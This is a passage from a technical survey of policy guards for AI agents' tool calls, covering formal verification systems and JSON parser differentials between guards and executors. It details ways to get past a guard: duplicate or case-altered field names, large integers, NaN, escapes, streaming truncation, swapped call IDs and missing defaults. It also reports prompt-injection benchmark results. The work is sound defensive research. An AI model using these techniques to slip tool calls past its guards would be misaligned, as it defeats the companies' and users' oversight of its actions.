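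These conditions do not require the tool to run the call in the context. A program that parses the model's text for the guard and then forwards the same text to a tool could satisfy both conditions and still run a different call, if the tool parses the text differently. The paper does not say whether the tool receives the checked object or parses the original bytes again, although a generous reading of "passes through" the guard would make the checked call the one that runs. The same gap affects approvals. A customer's confirmation counts only for one specific action with specific arguments, but those are the arguments the guard parsed, and the tool may parse different ones.

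The experiments revealed one fault in the representation of values. On $\tau^2$-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms, the guard stopped 1,702 calls. Adapter faults caused 72 of these denials, about 4%, and the authors trace them to the precision of prices. The guard denies a call when an evaluation fails, so these faults let no calls through. If the adapter had rounded the prices, the policy would have received ordinary numbers, and the theorem would have held for the rounded price. The count of 72 includes only faults that the system detected.

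The benchmark used 278 tasks and five models from the Qwen family. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs, compared with none when the guard was on. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this zero "holds by construction", because the guard enforces the same rules that define a violation. The guard reduced task success from 72.7% to 68.9% when it only refused calls. When it also reported which rule had failed, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

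A language model judged the same runs against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without the guard and 6.5% of those with the guard and its explanations. The authors audited the 88 guarded runs the judge flagged. In some, the judge had ignored evidence available to the guard, and in others the written policy had a requirement that the formal policy lacked. A smaller group had faulty consent records, such as an approval that omitted the customer's payment limit.

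On DTap, a benchmark of attempts to manipulate agents, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the authors gave the agents no permission to change anything. In telecom, where tasks rarely need such permission, the success rate on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The guard also stopped 5,792 calls whose effects it could not determine, almost half of them general shell commands.

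The paper also presents a search that edits a denied call and proves that the policy admits the edited version. It succeeded for 88 of 252 denials caused by argument values. The guard does not yet use this search while an agent is running. If it did, the edited call would still have to go through the ordinary check, because the proof holds only for the context in which the search found the edit.

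### Soteria and NOMOS

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a plan before the agent acts. A language model writes the plan as a set of states, with tool calls and conditions for moving from one state to the next. Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover, then checks that every tool call meets the tool's stated precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it complies with the policy. For example, a plan for cancelling a flight reservation must first confirm that the passenger has not flown any part of it.

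The proof describes each tool only by a contract, which states what the tool requires and what it returns, so it assumes that the contracts are accurate. It also assumes that the plan has no loops and that any values a language model computes along the way satisfy their stated conditions, which the system checks when the plan runs.

The model that carries out the plan can deviate from it, so Soteria also has a monitor that compares each proposed call with the policy and the record of earlier calls. He and colleagues do not prove the monitor's code correct. In their formal rules, the system sets aside a call with its arguments, asks for approval and then executes that same call, so the executor receives the object that was checked. They do not describe how the implementation writes or parses the call. They ran the tools for one benchmark on local MCP servers, which have to parse each call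 again.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a written policy into rules that block or allow calls. A language model extracts candidate rules, and a program checks whether each rule can work with the available tools. Yu, Kim and Choi call this static verification, but the program uses no prover. It compares sets of names taken from the rule, the tools' schemas and two tables prepared by a person. In one case, a rule that customers must be authenticated before any other action also blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate them. The checks do not establish that a rule has the same meaning as the original sentence. The program also checks rules one at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other.

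The NOMOS guard takes the tool's name, its arguments and a store of facts, and returns a verdict. The guard's description doesn't specify whether the tool receives the same arguments object or parses the call again.

One defect in NOMOS resembles a parser differential, although the cause was a wrong field name. A rule meant to block unknown recipients read the `recipient` field, but some of the tools it guarded had no such field. The rule treated the missing field as harmless, so it never blocked anything. In a test with simulated workplace messaging, attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. After an automatic check found the mismatch and substituted a broader rule, no attacks succeeded, but the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

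A prohibition like this one fails open, because it permits the call when the information it needs is missing. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer requirements, which fail closed, for approvals and authorization. The choice also matters for parser differentials, because a guard's parser may drop a field that the executor's parser keeps.

| System | What the authors prove or check | Representation checked | Who builds it | What the executor receives |
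|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenra | Allowed calls respect permissions, quotas, origins and approvals; certified changes keep old workflows | Parsed call with JSON arguments and handles | Trusted Python adapter and JSON decoder | Arguments from Python, which the authors assume match the checked ones |
| LeanGuard | The decision matches a separate definition in temporal logic | Parsed call, facts and history | Trusted adapter for each domain | Not stated |
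| Soteria | Plans meet tool contracts, cannot get stuck and comply with the policy | Plan before execution; single calls in an unproved monitor | Language model writes the plan; unproved code records the calls | The approved call in the formal rules; parsing and writing not described |
| NOMOS | Each rule can function with the declared tools (no prover) | Rules and tool schemas; at run time, tool name, arguments and facts | Language model and compiler build the rules; unproved code supplies the call | Not stated in the description of the guard |

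### Are the proofs empty?

A sceptic could say that such proofs are empty because the theorem restates the guard's decision rule, and the real failures happen in code that the theorem doesn't cover.

Some of the reported results support this charge. In one of Agenra's live tests, fixed attacks caused an unguarded Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simple handwritten guard with no proof. In Soteria's tests on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan led to 13 policy violations, a verified plan to 10, and a plan built from smaller verified plans to 12. Only adding the unproved monitor reduced violations to zero.

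Yu and colleagues also greatly reduced violations without a prover. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so their result is less circular than LeanGuard's zero violations. The share of state-changing calls that broke these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Most of the measured benefit across these systems seems to come from checking every call with ordinary deterministic code, whether or not anyone has proved that code correct.

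Errors in the trusted inputs also caused failures that no proof could prevent, although the proofs remained valid. When a tool in one of Agenra's tests deleted more than its declaration stated, the guard allowed the extra deletion. An early version of the report policy did not say where the message body had to come from, so it allowed five unwanted calls on replay. He et al. had to correct wrongly encoded rules while auditing their results.

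Proofs and automatic checks catch errors that ordinary tests can miss. Suppose an agent may delete file A and file B once each. The policy lists a permission for one deletion of B, then a permission for one deletion of A, and the guard uses the first permission that fits. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. Tests that delete either file alone, or B and then A, still pass. But if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, so it can no longer delete B and can delete A a second time, which the task forbids.

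Shivakumar and colleagues tested their checks on 51 changes of this kind. The checks certified all 21 changes that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the result does not show how often the checks would succeed on real maintenance work. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, the checks certify raising Alice's quota to two messages because every old workflow still works, but the agent can then send the report twice.

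NOMOS reports that without any of the checks, 8 of 14 generated airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. The benefit of LeanGuard's proof is harder to measure, because the paper does not report how many bugs were found while proving it. But code that evaluates nested conditions over time is easy to get wrong, and the proof covers every possible history, so it rules out a class of errors that a benchmark of a few hundred tasks could miss.

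Supporters can also reply that a proof narrows what a reviewer has to trust. A reviewer who accepts LeanGuard's proof can skip the code that evaluates rules and concentrate on the adapter and the 583 lines of policy written for $\tau^2$-bench. In one comparison, the Agenra adapter for the report task took 79 lines of code and 37 lines of declarations, not counting the general Python code for translation and transport. A person can read those lines in an afternoon. This benefit depends on a complete list of what the reviewer must still trust. Agenra's list includes the dispatch of the checked call, so a builder knows to test it. LeanGuard's stated conditions omit it, so a builder who satisfied them could wrongly believe that the theorem covers the call the tool runs.

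The charge of emptiness is therefore too strong, except when a zero violation rate is used as evidence about executed calls. LeanGuard's violation count could not reveal a parser differential, because Sankar and colleagues compute it by replaying the guard's own journal. If the guard recorded a refund of 40 and the tool paid 4000, the call would count as compliant. The benchmark also checks the final database state, which might expose the wrong payment, but the error would count as a failed task rather than a violation.

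## Reading the call and its JSON arguments

The proofs in the previous section all start from a parsed call. Other software has to find that call in the model's output and parse its arguments. Both steps require choices that no specification settles, and programmers can make them differently in different components.

### Finding the call in generated text

A model learns in training to write its calls in a particular format, which varies between model families. Grace Ableidinger and Sawyer Bowerman show three formats in an article for Red Hat. One model wraps a JSON object in a pair of tags. Another writes plain JSON but labels the arguments `parameters` instead of `arguments`. A third writes a special marker and then something like a line of Python, which for the refund would be `refund(order_id="A17", amount=450)`. The inference server needs a parser for each format. Zhu and colleagues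 note that in vLLM's automatic mode, the operator configures this parser, which is often written for a specific model.

The wrong parser may fail without an error message. A parser that looks for tags will treat a call without tags as prose, so the call never runs. One that expects the key `arguments` may return an empty set of values when the model wrote `parameters`. Some parsers take the first call in a response and drop the others. Many models write out their reasoning before the call, and a parser that misplaces the boundary between the two can pick up values from a draft the model discarded. Ableidinger and Bowerman warn that a minor model update can cause the same failures in a system that used to work, but they do not measure how often any of these failures happen.

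Extraction errors usually don't break the guard's guarantee, because the guard and the executor both receive whatever the server extracted. The exception is a guard that searches the model's raw output for calls itself. If its extractor misses a call, the guard has nothing to deny, so the rule that a guard should deny whatever it cannot parse does not help. A guard is therefore safer when it runs just before the application executes a tool than when it runs as the model produces text.

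### Incomplete and malformed calls

Servers often stream a call, which means that they send it in pieces while the model is still writing. Some client libraries include a partial parser, which closes any open string, list or object and returns the value so far, so that an application can display progress. This is unsafe as a basis for a decision, because a JSON number has no closing mark. Suppose the model is writing a count of 12 and the connection fails after the first digit:

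```
sent in full:    {"count": 12}
received:        {"count": 1
after closing:   {"count": 1}
```

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut JSON argument documents at ten points and gave the pieces to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, the partial parser of LangChain, a widely used agent framework, returned 1. The result is valid JSON and satisfies any schema that asks for an integer, but the original count was 12. Another framework passed the unparsed text on as a string, and strict parsers in Python and Go rejected it.

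In the refund example, the model might write 4500. A guard that decides after three digits reads 450 and approves, while an executor that waits for the end of the stream pays 4500. Closing an open string can also shorten order A173 to A17, and a cut between two fields loses the later field without a trace. The guard therefore has to wait until the server signals that the call is complete.

Streaming can also corrupt a call that arrives in full. Some servers reparse the model's text each time it grows, write the result as JSON, and send only the part they have not yet sent. Suppose the model writes the order number twice, first as A17 and then as B2045. The server sends everything up to `A17`, holding back the closing quotation mark. After the second copy arrives, the server writes the call with B2045, skips as many characters as it has already sent, and sends the rest, which begins with `45`.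 The client receives order A1745, which neither copy contains. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found this behaviour in vLLM's parser for Python-style calls. The same parser kept the last copy when it read the whole response at once. They also cite a JSON library whose streaming mode skipped a limit that it enforced on complete input. A builder should therefore treat a library's streaming and complete modes as two parsers.

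Models also write malformed calls. A strict parser rejects these, while a lenient one repairs them by adding a missing bracket, for example, or removing a stray comma. Consider an amount with a thousands separator:

```
{"order_id": "A17", "amount": 4,500}
```

A value written as 4,500 in a JSON object is invalid, because a name has to follow the comma. A lenient parser can repair it by removing the comma and reading 4500, or by keeping the 4 and discarding the rest. Both are reasonable guesses, and no standard defines how to repair JSON, so two lenient parsers may produce different values. Repair doesn't weaken the guarantee if one component repairs the text before the guard and everything after it uses the repaired version. If the guard repairs only its own copy and forwards the original, the executor may repair it differently.

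### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls as the model writes them. Before the model chooses each token, the server excludes every token that could not lead to text matching a grammar, which it usually derives from the tool's schema. Any completed call therefore matches the grammar.

The guarantee limits which schemas a developer can use. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's strict mode requires every object to forbid extra fields and mark all its fields as required, so an optional value has to be written as null. Google's Gemini supports only part of a different schema language. In tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, Gemini and OpenAI's strict mode each rejected all 80 requests with a schema that used `oneOf`, a keyword for choosing between alternatives. OpenAI's default mode accepted the same schema. A developer who uses several providers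 may have to simplify the schema or maintain a version for each.

Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of what the model generates. Each partial text can still become a valid call, but the model may reach its output limit first and leave the text truncated. The grammar may also allow texts that later parsers read differently. For example, a general JSON grammar lets the model write two `amount` fields, while a grammar that lists each field once in a fixed order does not. An integer `amount` can also have twenty digits unless the schema sets a maximum.

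Constraining the model's output can still help a builder a good deal, because a call in a narrow, predictable form leaves lenient parsers fewer ambiguities to resolve. But the agreement condition concerns the bytes that reach the guard, and a gateway may have rewritten those after the model produced them.

### Matching decisions and results to calls

A model can request several calls in one response. Each call carries an ID, and the application attaches the same ID to the result so that the model can tell which answer belongs to which call. The guard's decisions have to stay attached to the right calls too. Suppose a response contains two refunds:

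```
call_1:  refund 40 on order A17
call_2:  refund 4000 on order B20
```

The guard allows the first call and denies the second, and it records the decisions by position. The executor receives a list of approved calls and looks up each one by its ID. If something has swapped the IDs, the first entry on the list points to the denied refund of 4000, and the executor pays it even though both components parsed every argument identically. The agreement condition must therefore cover the link between a decision and its call as well as the call's contents.

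Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a response with one permitted read and one forbidden deletion, plus five variants in which an ID was repeated, swapped, missing or unknown, or the results came back in reverse order. They ran each of the six under three lookup rules: take the first match, take the last match, or take the first match and fall back on position. The deletion ran in 10 of the 18 combinations. It ran under every rule when an ID was swapped or missing or the results were reversed, and only under the last-match rule when an ID was repeated.

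In four of the five variants, a component that matched results by position also gave the model one call's result as the answer to another call. An agent that wrongly believes a refund failed may request it again. The researchers wrote the guard and the lookup rules themselves, so these results show that plausible rules fail but don't measure how many products use them.

An approval tied only to a call's ID is also weak, because the call can change while the ID stays the same. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cite an attack on human approval in which a pending call changed after a person had reviewed it, and the approval still appeared to apply.

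### The choices JSON leaves open

Once the software has a complete call, it has to parse the arguments. Bray's standard allows a parser to limit the size of a JSON text, the depth of its nesting, the length of its strings, and the range and precision of its numbers. Differences in these limits mostly cause splits, while differentials come from a few other choices.

The JSON standard states that the names within an object "SHOULD be unique" and describes the behaviour of software that receives repeated names as "unpredictable". It notes that many parsers report only the last name/value pair, others reject the object, and some return every pair. It does not mention keeping the first pair, as a SQL Server function does.

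Bray had only recently discovered that JSON allows repeated names in an object when he wrote the blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013). He compared three definitions of JSON. json.org did not mention repeated names, the internet standard of the time advised against them, and the JavaScript standard specified that a later value overwrites an earlier one. The definitions still differ. In October 2025 a reader reported that the advice against repeated names in Bray's own standard contradicts ECMA-404, another JSON standard, which has no such rule. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025), a reviewer rejected the report the next day. Bray's standard already acknowledges that ECMA-404 permits practices that Bray's standard advises against.

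Letter case causes a less visible problem. The standard recommends comparing names character by character after decoding, so `amount` and `Amount` are different names. But many programs decode an object directly into a structure with declared fields, and the standard does not govern how a library matches names to those fields. Go's original JSON package ignores case and keeps the last match. Consider this call:

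```json
{"order_id": "A17", "amount": 4000, "Amount": 40}
```

A guard that uses the Go package reads an amount of 40. An executor that matches names exactly reads 4000 and ignores `Amount` as an unknown field. A check for repeated names passes, because the standard does not count these names as repeated.

Programs can read the same large integer differently, depending on how they store numbers. Most software uses double precision, a format with 53 binary digits of accuracy. Under the JSON standard, implementations will agree exactly on integers between -(2^53)+1 and (2^53)-1, but agreement outside that range is not guaranteed. Suppose an order has the number 9007199254740993, which is 2^53 + 1. Python reads it exactly, but JavaScript's usual parser rounds it to 9007199254740992. A guard written in JavaScript may then confirm that the customer owns the order ending in 992 while a Python executor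 refunds the one ending in 993. Agenra's two processes might decode a long account number differently for the same reason.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tried 20 integers too large for 64 bits. One official MCP library accepted them and another rejected them, which is a split. A third component accepted them but converted them to floating-point numbers, losing the last digits, which is a differential.

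The JSON standard excludes NaN ("not a number") and infinity, but it also allows parsers to accept extensions, and Python's parser accepts NaN by default. The number 1e999 follows the grammar but is too large for double precision to represent. Python turns it into infinity, while one of the MCP libraries rejects it.

NaN can undermine a policy even before a second parser reads the call, because every size comparison with NaN is false. A rule that permits a refund if `amount < 500` will not permit NaN, but a rule that forbids a refund if `amount >= 500` will not forbid it either. If a broader rule permits refunds, the prohibition therefore fails open and the call goes through. The executor may then reject the value or pass it to payment code that nobody tested with NaN.

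The standard also states that "Any character may be escaped", meaning that a backslash and a code can stand in for the character. The letter a may appear as `\u0061`. Parsers handle this consistently, and none of the parser pairs that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared disagreed on their three inputs with escapes. The trouble comes from filters that search the raw text without parsing it. Suppose a filter blocks any call that contains the word "payroll":

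```json
{"filename": "p\u0061yroll.txt"}
```

The filter does not find the word, so the executor opens payroll.txt. The filter counts here as a parser that returns the text as written. The same check applied to the decoded file name would block the call.

Some escapes have no agreed meaning. Escaping a character outside the basic Unicode range takes a pair of codes, but the grammar allows half of a pair to appear alone. According to Bray's standard, programs reading such a string may return different lengths for it or even crash.

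### Stricter rules: I-JSON and Go's newer package

A stricter format can remove some of these choices. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a restricted version of JSON for internet protocols. It forbids repeated names, including names that match only after escapes are decoded, such as `amount` and `\u0061mount`. It also forbids unpaired surrogates, the half-characters described above. A receiver may reject a message that breaks these rules, and a protocol can require it to.

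I-JSON's rules for numbers are less strict. It recommends against values beyond double precision, and senders cannot expect a receiver to treat an integer above (2^53)-1 as exact. It recommends encoding such numbers as strings, which works well for order numbers because they aren't used in arithmetic. I-JSON doesn't restrict letter case, so a message with both `amount` and `Amount` is valid. It also recommends that protocols ignore names they do not recognize. This makes it easier to change a format, but it is a risk when a guard ignores a field that the executor uses.

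Go's developers made similar choices in a new JSON package. The Go Blog introduced it as an experiment in Go 1.25, and it became generally available in Go 1.27, released in August (Go, 2026). The new package rejects repeated names and invalid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text as bytes. The old package silently replaces invalid bytes with a substitute character, so two different file names can become the same one. The new package also matches names exactly by default, according to Go's *Package json*. The Go developers call the old package's looser matching "a surprising default" in test code that lists the differences between the two.

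| Choice | JSON standard | I-JSON | Go's original package | Go's newer package, by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | Advised against | Forbidden | Keeps the last | Rejects |
| `amount` and `Amount` | Different names | Different names | Same field | Different names |
| Invalid UTF-8 | UTF-8 required between separate systems | UTF-8 required | Replaces the bytes | Rejects |
| Integer above 2^53 | Allowed, but exactness not assured | Sender cannot rely on exactness | Depends on the field's type | Depends on the field's type |

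Installing the new version of Go does not change how an existing program reads JSON. The old package now runs on the new code but keeps its old behaviour, and Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* says the package will never go away. The Go Blog ranked it as the fifth most imported Go package, so its rules for names will probably remain in use for years.

Upgrading only one component can create a differential. Suppose the guard and the executor both use the old package, and a call contains `amount` as 40 and then `Amount` as 4000. Both read 4000, and the guard denies the call. If only the guard moves to the new package, it reads 40, ignores the unknown field `Amount` and approves the call, but the executor still reads 4000. Setting the new package to reject unknown names prevents this. With that option set, it rejected all 22 inputs with repeated or disguised names that Santos-Grueiro and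 Romero-Ruiz tried.

### How many parser pairs disagree

Those 22 inputs come from the broadest comparison so far of parsers in the tool-call path. Seven repeat a name exactly, four repeat a name with an invisible null character at the end, and 11 spell a name in a different letter case. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave them to 12 parser configurations from Python, Go, official MCP libraries and agent frameworks. One configuration was included only to isolate a single behaviour. The other 11 are deployed software and form 55 pairs. In 43 of those pairs, the two parsers read different values for the field being tested on at least one input. No pair disagreed on the ordinary inputs used as controls.

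The 43 disagreeing pairs result almost entirely from how the parsers are designed. Six of the 11 parsers return a general map that contains every name as written, and the other five fill in the fields that a tool declares. All 30 pairs with one parser of each design disagree. Python set to keep the first copy disagrees with the five other parsers that return a map, which adds five pairs. Three Go decoders ignore letter case and two MCP libraries do not, which adds six. In the last two pairs, an older version of the Go library segmentio, which ignored a trailing null character, disagrees with the other two Go decoders. The choice of programming language matters less, since the two MCP libraries agreed on all 22 inputs, while two decoders written in Go did not.

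The figure should be discounted somewhat, because Python keeps the first copy only if a developer configures it to, and the maintainers of segmentio have since fixed the older version. Without these two parsers, 24 of the remaining 36 pairs still disagree. The figure should also be discounted because the 11 inputs with altered letter case contain only the altered spelling. A parser that matches names exactly finds no value in them, so a guard that requires the field would deny the call. A call would need both spellings to get past such a guard.

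The ten models mentioned earlier wrote none of these names into the call itself. In November 2026 the researchers had them read a document with instructions to copy its contents byte for byte and let later values override earlier ones, which encourages repeating a name. Each model made 25 attempts, but a repeated name would have been visible in only 75 of the 250, because in the others the provider or a router had already parsed the call before the interface returned it. Another 120 attempts with raw text, using prompts that explicitly asked for both copies, also produced none. Zero in 195 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and the attempts used only a few prompts.

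Escapes got through more often but caused no harm. Four of six commercial models carried an escaped word into their arguments in 99 of 100 attempts. Where the raw text was visible, the model had either decoded the word, so a filter would detect it, or turned the backslash into an ordinary character, so the executor would not decode the word.

### Three advisories from 2026

The official Go library for MCP parsed protocol messages with Go's original JSON package, so it accepted `Method` in place of `method`, although JSON-RPC requires exact names. It also treated two unusual characters, the old long s and the kelvin symbol, as the letters s and k. A guard that checked only for exact names could miss a field that the library then acted on. OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, notes that the Python and TypeScript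 libraries would have rejected such messages. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, in the US government's database, classifies the fault as both a case-sensitivity error and an interpretation conflict. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.3.1 by switching to segmentio's JSON package.

Three weeks later, OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character* (2026) reported a fault in the replacement, segmentio, which ignored a null character at the end of a name (GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj). If a message contained a name both with and without the null character, segmentio used whichever copy came last. Segmentio 0.5.4 and version 1.4.1 of the MCP library fixed this.

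Anyone who uses segmentio elsewhere should also check how it treats letter case. OSV describes it as a case-sensitive decoder, but it matched names regardless of case when Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz ran it by itself. The MCP library's protection presumably depends on the settings it passes to segmentio.

A third advisory concerns Envoy AI Gateway, which forwards requests to model providers and MCP servers. GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) (GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg) attributes the fault to two parsers that ignored case, one in the MCP library and one called sonic. Envoy AI Gateway (2026) had announced the switch to sonic in its January notes for version 0.5, as a way to reduce latency. When a message contained two spellings of a name that differed only in case, the gateway could pick the value under the wrong spelling and forward a new message with that value under the correct name. If a guard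 in front of the gateway had read the value under the correct spelling, it had approved a different call. The tool server received only the new message, which had one reading, so even a strict parser there could not have detected the change.

Version 0.6.0 fixed the mismatch by making the gateway case-sensitive and updating the MCP library. According to the release notes (Envoy AI Gateway, 2026), the old behaviour had occasionally caused errors with certain providers' messages. The mismatch therefore affected ordinary traffic as well as constructed messages, although the notes describe only rejected requests, not wrong calls.

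The severity ratings vary more than the causes. The two faults in the MCP library scored 7.0 and 8.2 out of 10, and the one in the gateway scored 3.7. The gateway's score comes from an older version of the scoring system and assumes that an attack is difficult and its effect limited. The low score is little reassurance to a company that relies on a guard in front of the gateway, because the fault defeats the guard.

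### Do disagreements that need a rewriter matter?

If models do not write repeated or disguised names into a call, some other program has to put them there. Whoever controls a program in the path of the call may be able to do worse things than repeat a name, depending on where in the path that program is.

The objection is right about a program between the guard and the executor, which can replace the approved refund with another one even if both parsers are identical. Authenticating the message prevents this. An attacker who acts before the guard gains little by openly replacing the refund, because the guard will read 4000 and deny it. That attacker needs a parser differential, so that the guard reads 40 and the executor reads 4000. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz chose not to report the streaming fault in vLLM partly because anyone who could trigger it in transit already controls the call.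 That reasoning is sound for a parser that runs before the guard, since the guard checks its output, but it would not hold for a parser in the executor.

A client library that parses the call and writes it again narrows the opportunity further by removing repeated names and unnecessary escapes. An attacker who relies on either would have to sit between that library and the guard. Names in a different letter case, or with a null character at the end, survive the rewriting. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cite a survey of 428 API routers, which sit between the library and the guard and pass requests on to model providers. Some of the routers altered calls, and none of the four agent frameworks in the survey checked whether a response had been altered.

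In many deployments, an attacker can send a message directly and does not need to intercept one. For example, a company may put a guard in front of a tool server shared by dozens of agents and scripts. Whoever writes a client for that server chooses the bytes it sends, with or without a model. The advisory on letter case in the MCP library describes this situation, in which a malicious "peer" sends the message. The database CouchDB had a similar weakness in 2017, when two of its parsers resolved a repeated name differently, which let users make themselves administrators.

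Evidence from deployed agents is still thin. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent nine private reports to eight projects, and found three deployed products in which the check and the action treated letter case differently. This evidence does not show how often anyone has exploited such a fault. Repeated names in the outer call deserve little attention when an agent's guard and tools run in one process and share a parsed object. They deserve much more in a gateway that accepts calls over a network, and in any system whose builder claims that a policy holds for every input. When a tool takes JSON text inside an argument, the problem can arise even if nothing rewrites the model's output, because models do copy repeated and disguised names into such text.

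## Applying the schema: types, defaults and undeclared fields

Two components can parse the same JSON into the same value and still act on different calls, because many components change the value when they apply the tool's schema. A component may convert the string "12" to a number, add a default value for a field the model left out, or drop a field the schema does not name.

### Validating a call and changing it

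A JSON Schema validator checks a value against a schema without changing it, and returns whether the value is valid, usually with a list of errors. If the model writes the refund amount as the text "450", a validator reports an error, whereas schema coercion would convert the text to a number. JSON Schema defines which values are valid but not how to convert invalid ones, so conversion rules differ between libraries.

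A schema can use the keyword `default` to record a value for a missing field, but an ordinary validator treats the keyword as a note and adds nothing. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave a schema with defaults to four ordinary validators and to a program that fills defaults in. The program's call differed from those of all four validators.

If two components only validate a call and they disagree, one accepts it and the other rejects it, which is a split. A differential occurs when only one component changes the call, so both accept it but with different values.

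Validators also enforce only what the schema expresses in its keywords. In a banking example from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the rule that large transfers need a compliance code appears only in the description of an amount field. Validators ignore descriptions, so a large transfer without the code passes validation.

### Numbers written as text

The official MCP libraries differ in how they handle a number written as text. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent the text "12" for an integer field, one library's server converted it to 12 and another's rejected it. Including the 20 oversized integers mentioned earlier, the libraries disagreed on 21 of the 22 type inputs that at least one of them accepted, but these disagreements reflect only two design decisions.

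General-purpose JSON parsers leave a quoted number such as "4500" as text, so there is a differential if the guard uses one and the executor converts the text to a number. Whether the guard still enforces a refund limit depends on how it compares values. If the amount is the text "4500" and the limit is the number 500, Python raises an error and JavaScript converts the text to a number before comparing. But if the limit is also text, perhaps because it came from a configuration file, both languages compare the two character by character. "4500" then counts as less than "500" because 4 comes before 5, so the guard approves the refund and the executor pays 4500.

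Such text can come from the model or the provider without anyone tampering with the call. *Bedrock Converse API with tool use drop integers ≥ 2^31*, a user's report on AWS's question-and-answer site, describes tests of an AWS interface to models from several companies. The user declared three integer fields and asked a Llama 3.1 model to fill them. The interface returned 2^31 - 1 and 2^53 as text, but for 2^31 and 2^32 it returned a call with no arguments. Calls from a Mistral model also lost their arguments when the integers were large.

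A later answer attributed the behaviour to the individual models and mentioned support for a broader range of numbers, but gave no date for a full fix. Nobody on the page reports repeating the test, so the current behaviour is uncertain. A builder who depends on large integers can check it by running the user's short test program on the model in question.

### Fields that the call leaves out

Models routinely omit optional fields. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz had six commercial models each make 40 calls to a tool that had an optional field with a default value. Five of the six omitted the field in every call. A component that fills in defaults and one that does not will therefore have different versions of the same call in ordinary traffic.

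Suppose the refund tool has an optional field `speed` with the default "instant", and the company forbids instant refunds. A policy in Cedar, the language of AWS's guard, might contain this rule:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.input has speed && context.input.speed == "instant" };
```

The operator `has` tests whether a field is present. If the model omits `speed` and the guard does not fill it in, the rule does not apply. The guard allows the call, the executor adds "instant", and the customer gets a refund that the company forbids. It is safer to name the one value that the company accepts:

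```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { context.input has speed && context.input.speed == "standard" };
```

This rule blocks the call when the field is missing. One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud software, recommends the same pattern for any field that may be missing.

Leaving out the `has` test is worse, because reading a missing field causes an error and, according to Cedar's security guide, the engine ignores a policy that produces an error. This is safe for a permit, since it only removes a permission, but ignoring a forbid removes a prohibition. The Cedar 4.11.0 source code has no other way of handling errors. An application can protect itself by treating an "allow" as a denial whenever the engine also reports an error, an option One Cloud Please suggests.

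To find out how common such schemas are, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the descriptions of 5,778 tools from 106 MCP servers, made up of the 100 most-used servers in the public registry Smithery and six official reference servers. The tools had 4,693 distinct schemas. The researchers checked each schema with two validator libraries under two versions of JSON Schema. They also compared a call without its optional fields before and after filling in the defaults. For 558 schemas, or 11.9%, the components produced different arguments or verdicts. Defaults caused the difference in 541 of these. In the other 17, the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid.

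The 11.9% is the share of schemas that make a disagreement possible, not the share of deployed guards and executors that disagree, because two components that fill in the same defaults end up with the same call. A changed default, such as the number of results on a page, may also be irrelevant to the policy.

The survey also misses defaults that exist only in a tool's code. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (chaosreload, 2026), a hands-on test of AWS's guard, uses a refund tool whose schema declares an optional reason with no default. The tool's code inserts "no reason" when the field is missing. That default is harmless, but code could set a currency or an account in the same way. A guard can't get such a default from the schema, so a reviewer has to read the code or make the field required.

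### Fields that the schema does not declare

In the survey by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level, at least as the registry served it. One likely reason is that software generates many of these schemas. Fox (2026) gives an example from FastMCP, a Python library for building tool servers, which generates a schema from the parameters of a function that records expenses. The schema gives the function's `float` amount the type `number` and lists the required fields, but it does not forbid undeclared ones.

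A component that receives an undeclared field can keep it, drop it or reject the call. The official MCP libraries that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested drop it before the tool's code runs. Some gateways keep every field when they translate a call from one provider's format to another's. In the earlier case, where a field the guard never examined changed the command a tool ran, the field reached the tool through a layer that copied the gateways' behaviour. The official library alone would have dropped it.

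A builder can close the schema by setting `additionalProperties` to false, which makes the guard deny any call with an undeclared field. The setting applies only to the object in which it appears, so each nested object needs its own. When the tool's developer adds an optional field, the guard will reject every call that uses it until someone updates its copy of the schema. For a tool that moves money or deletes data, this extra maintenance is probably worthwhile, because someone should review the new field before an agent uses it.

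### Versions and copies of a schema

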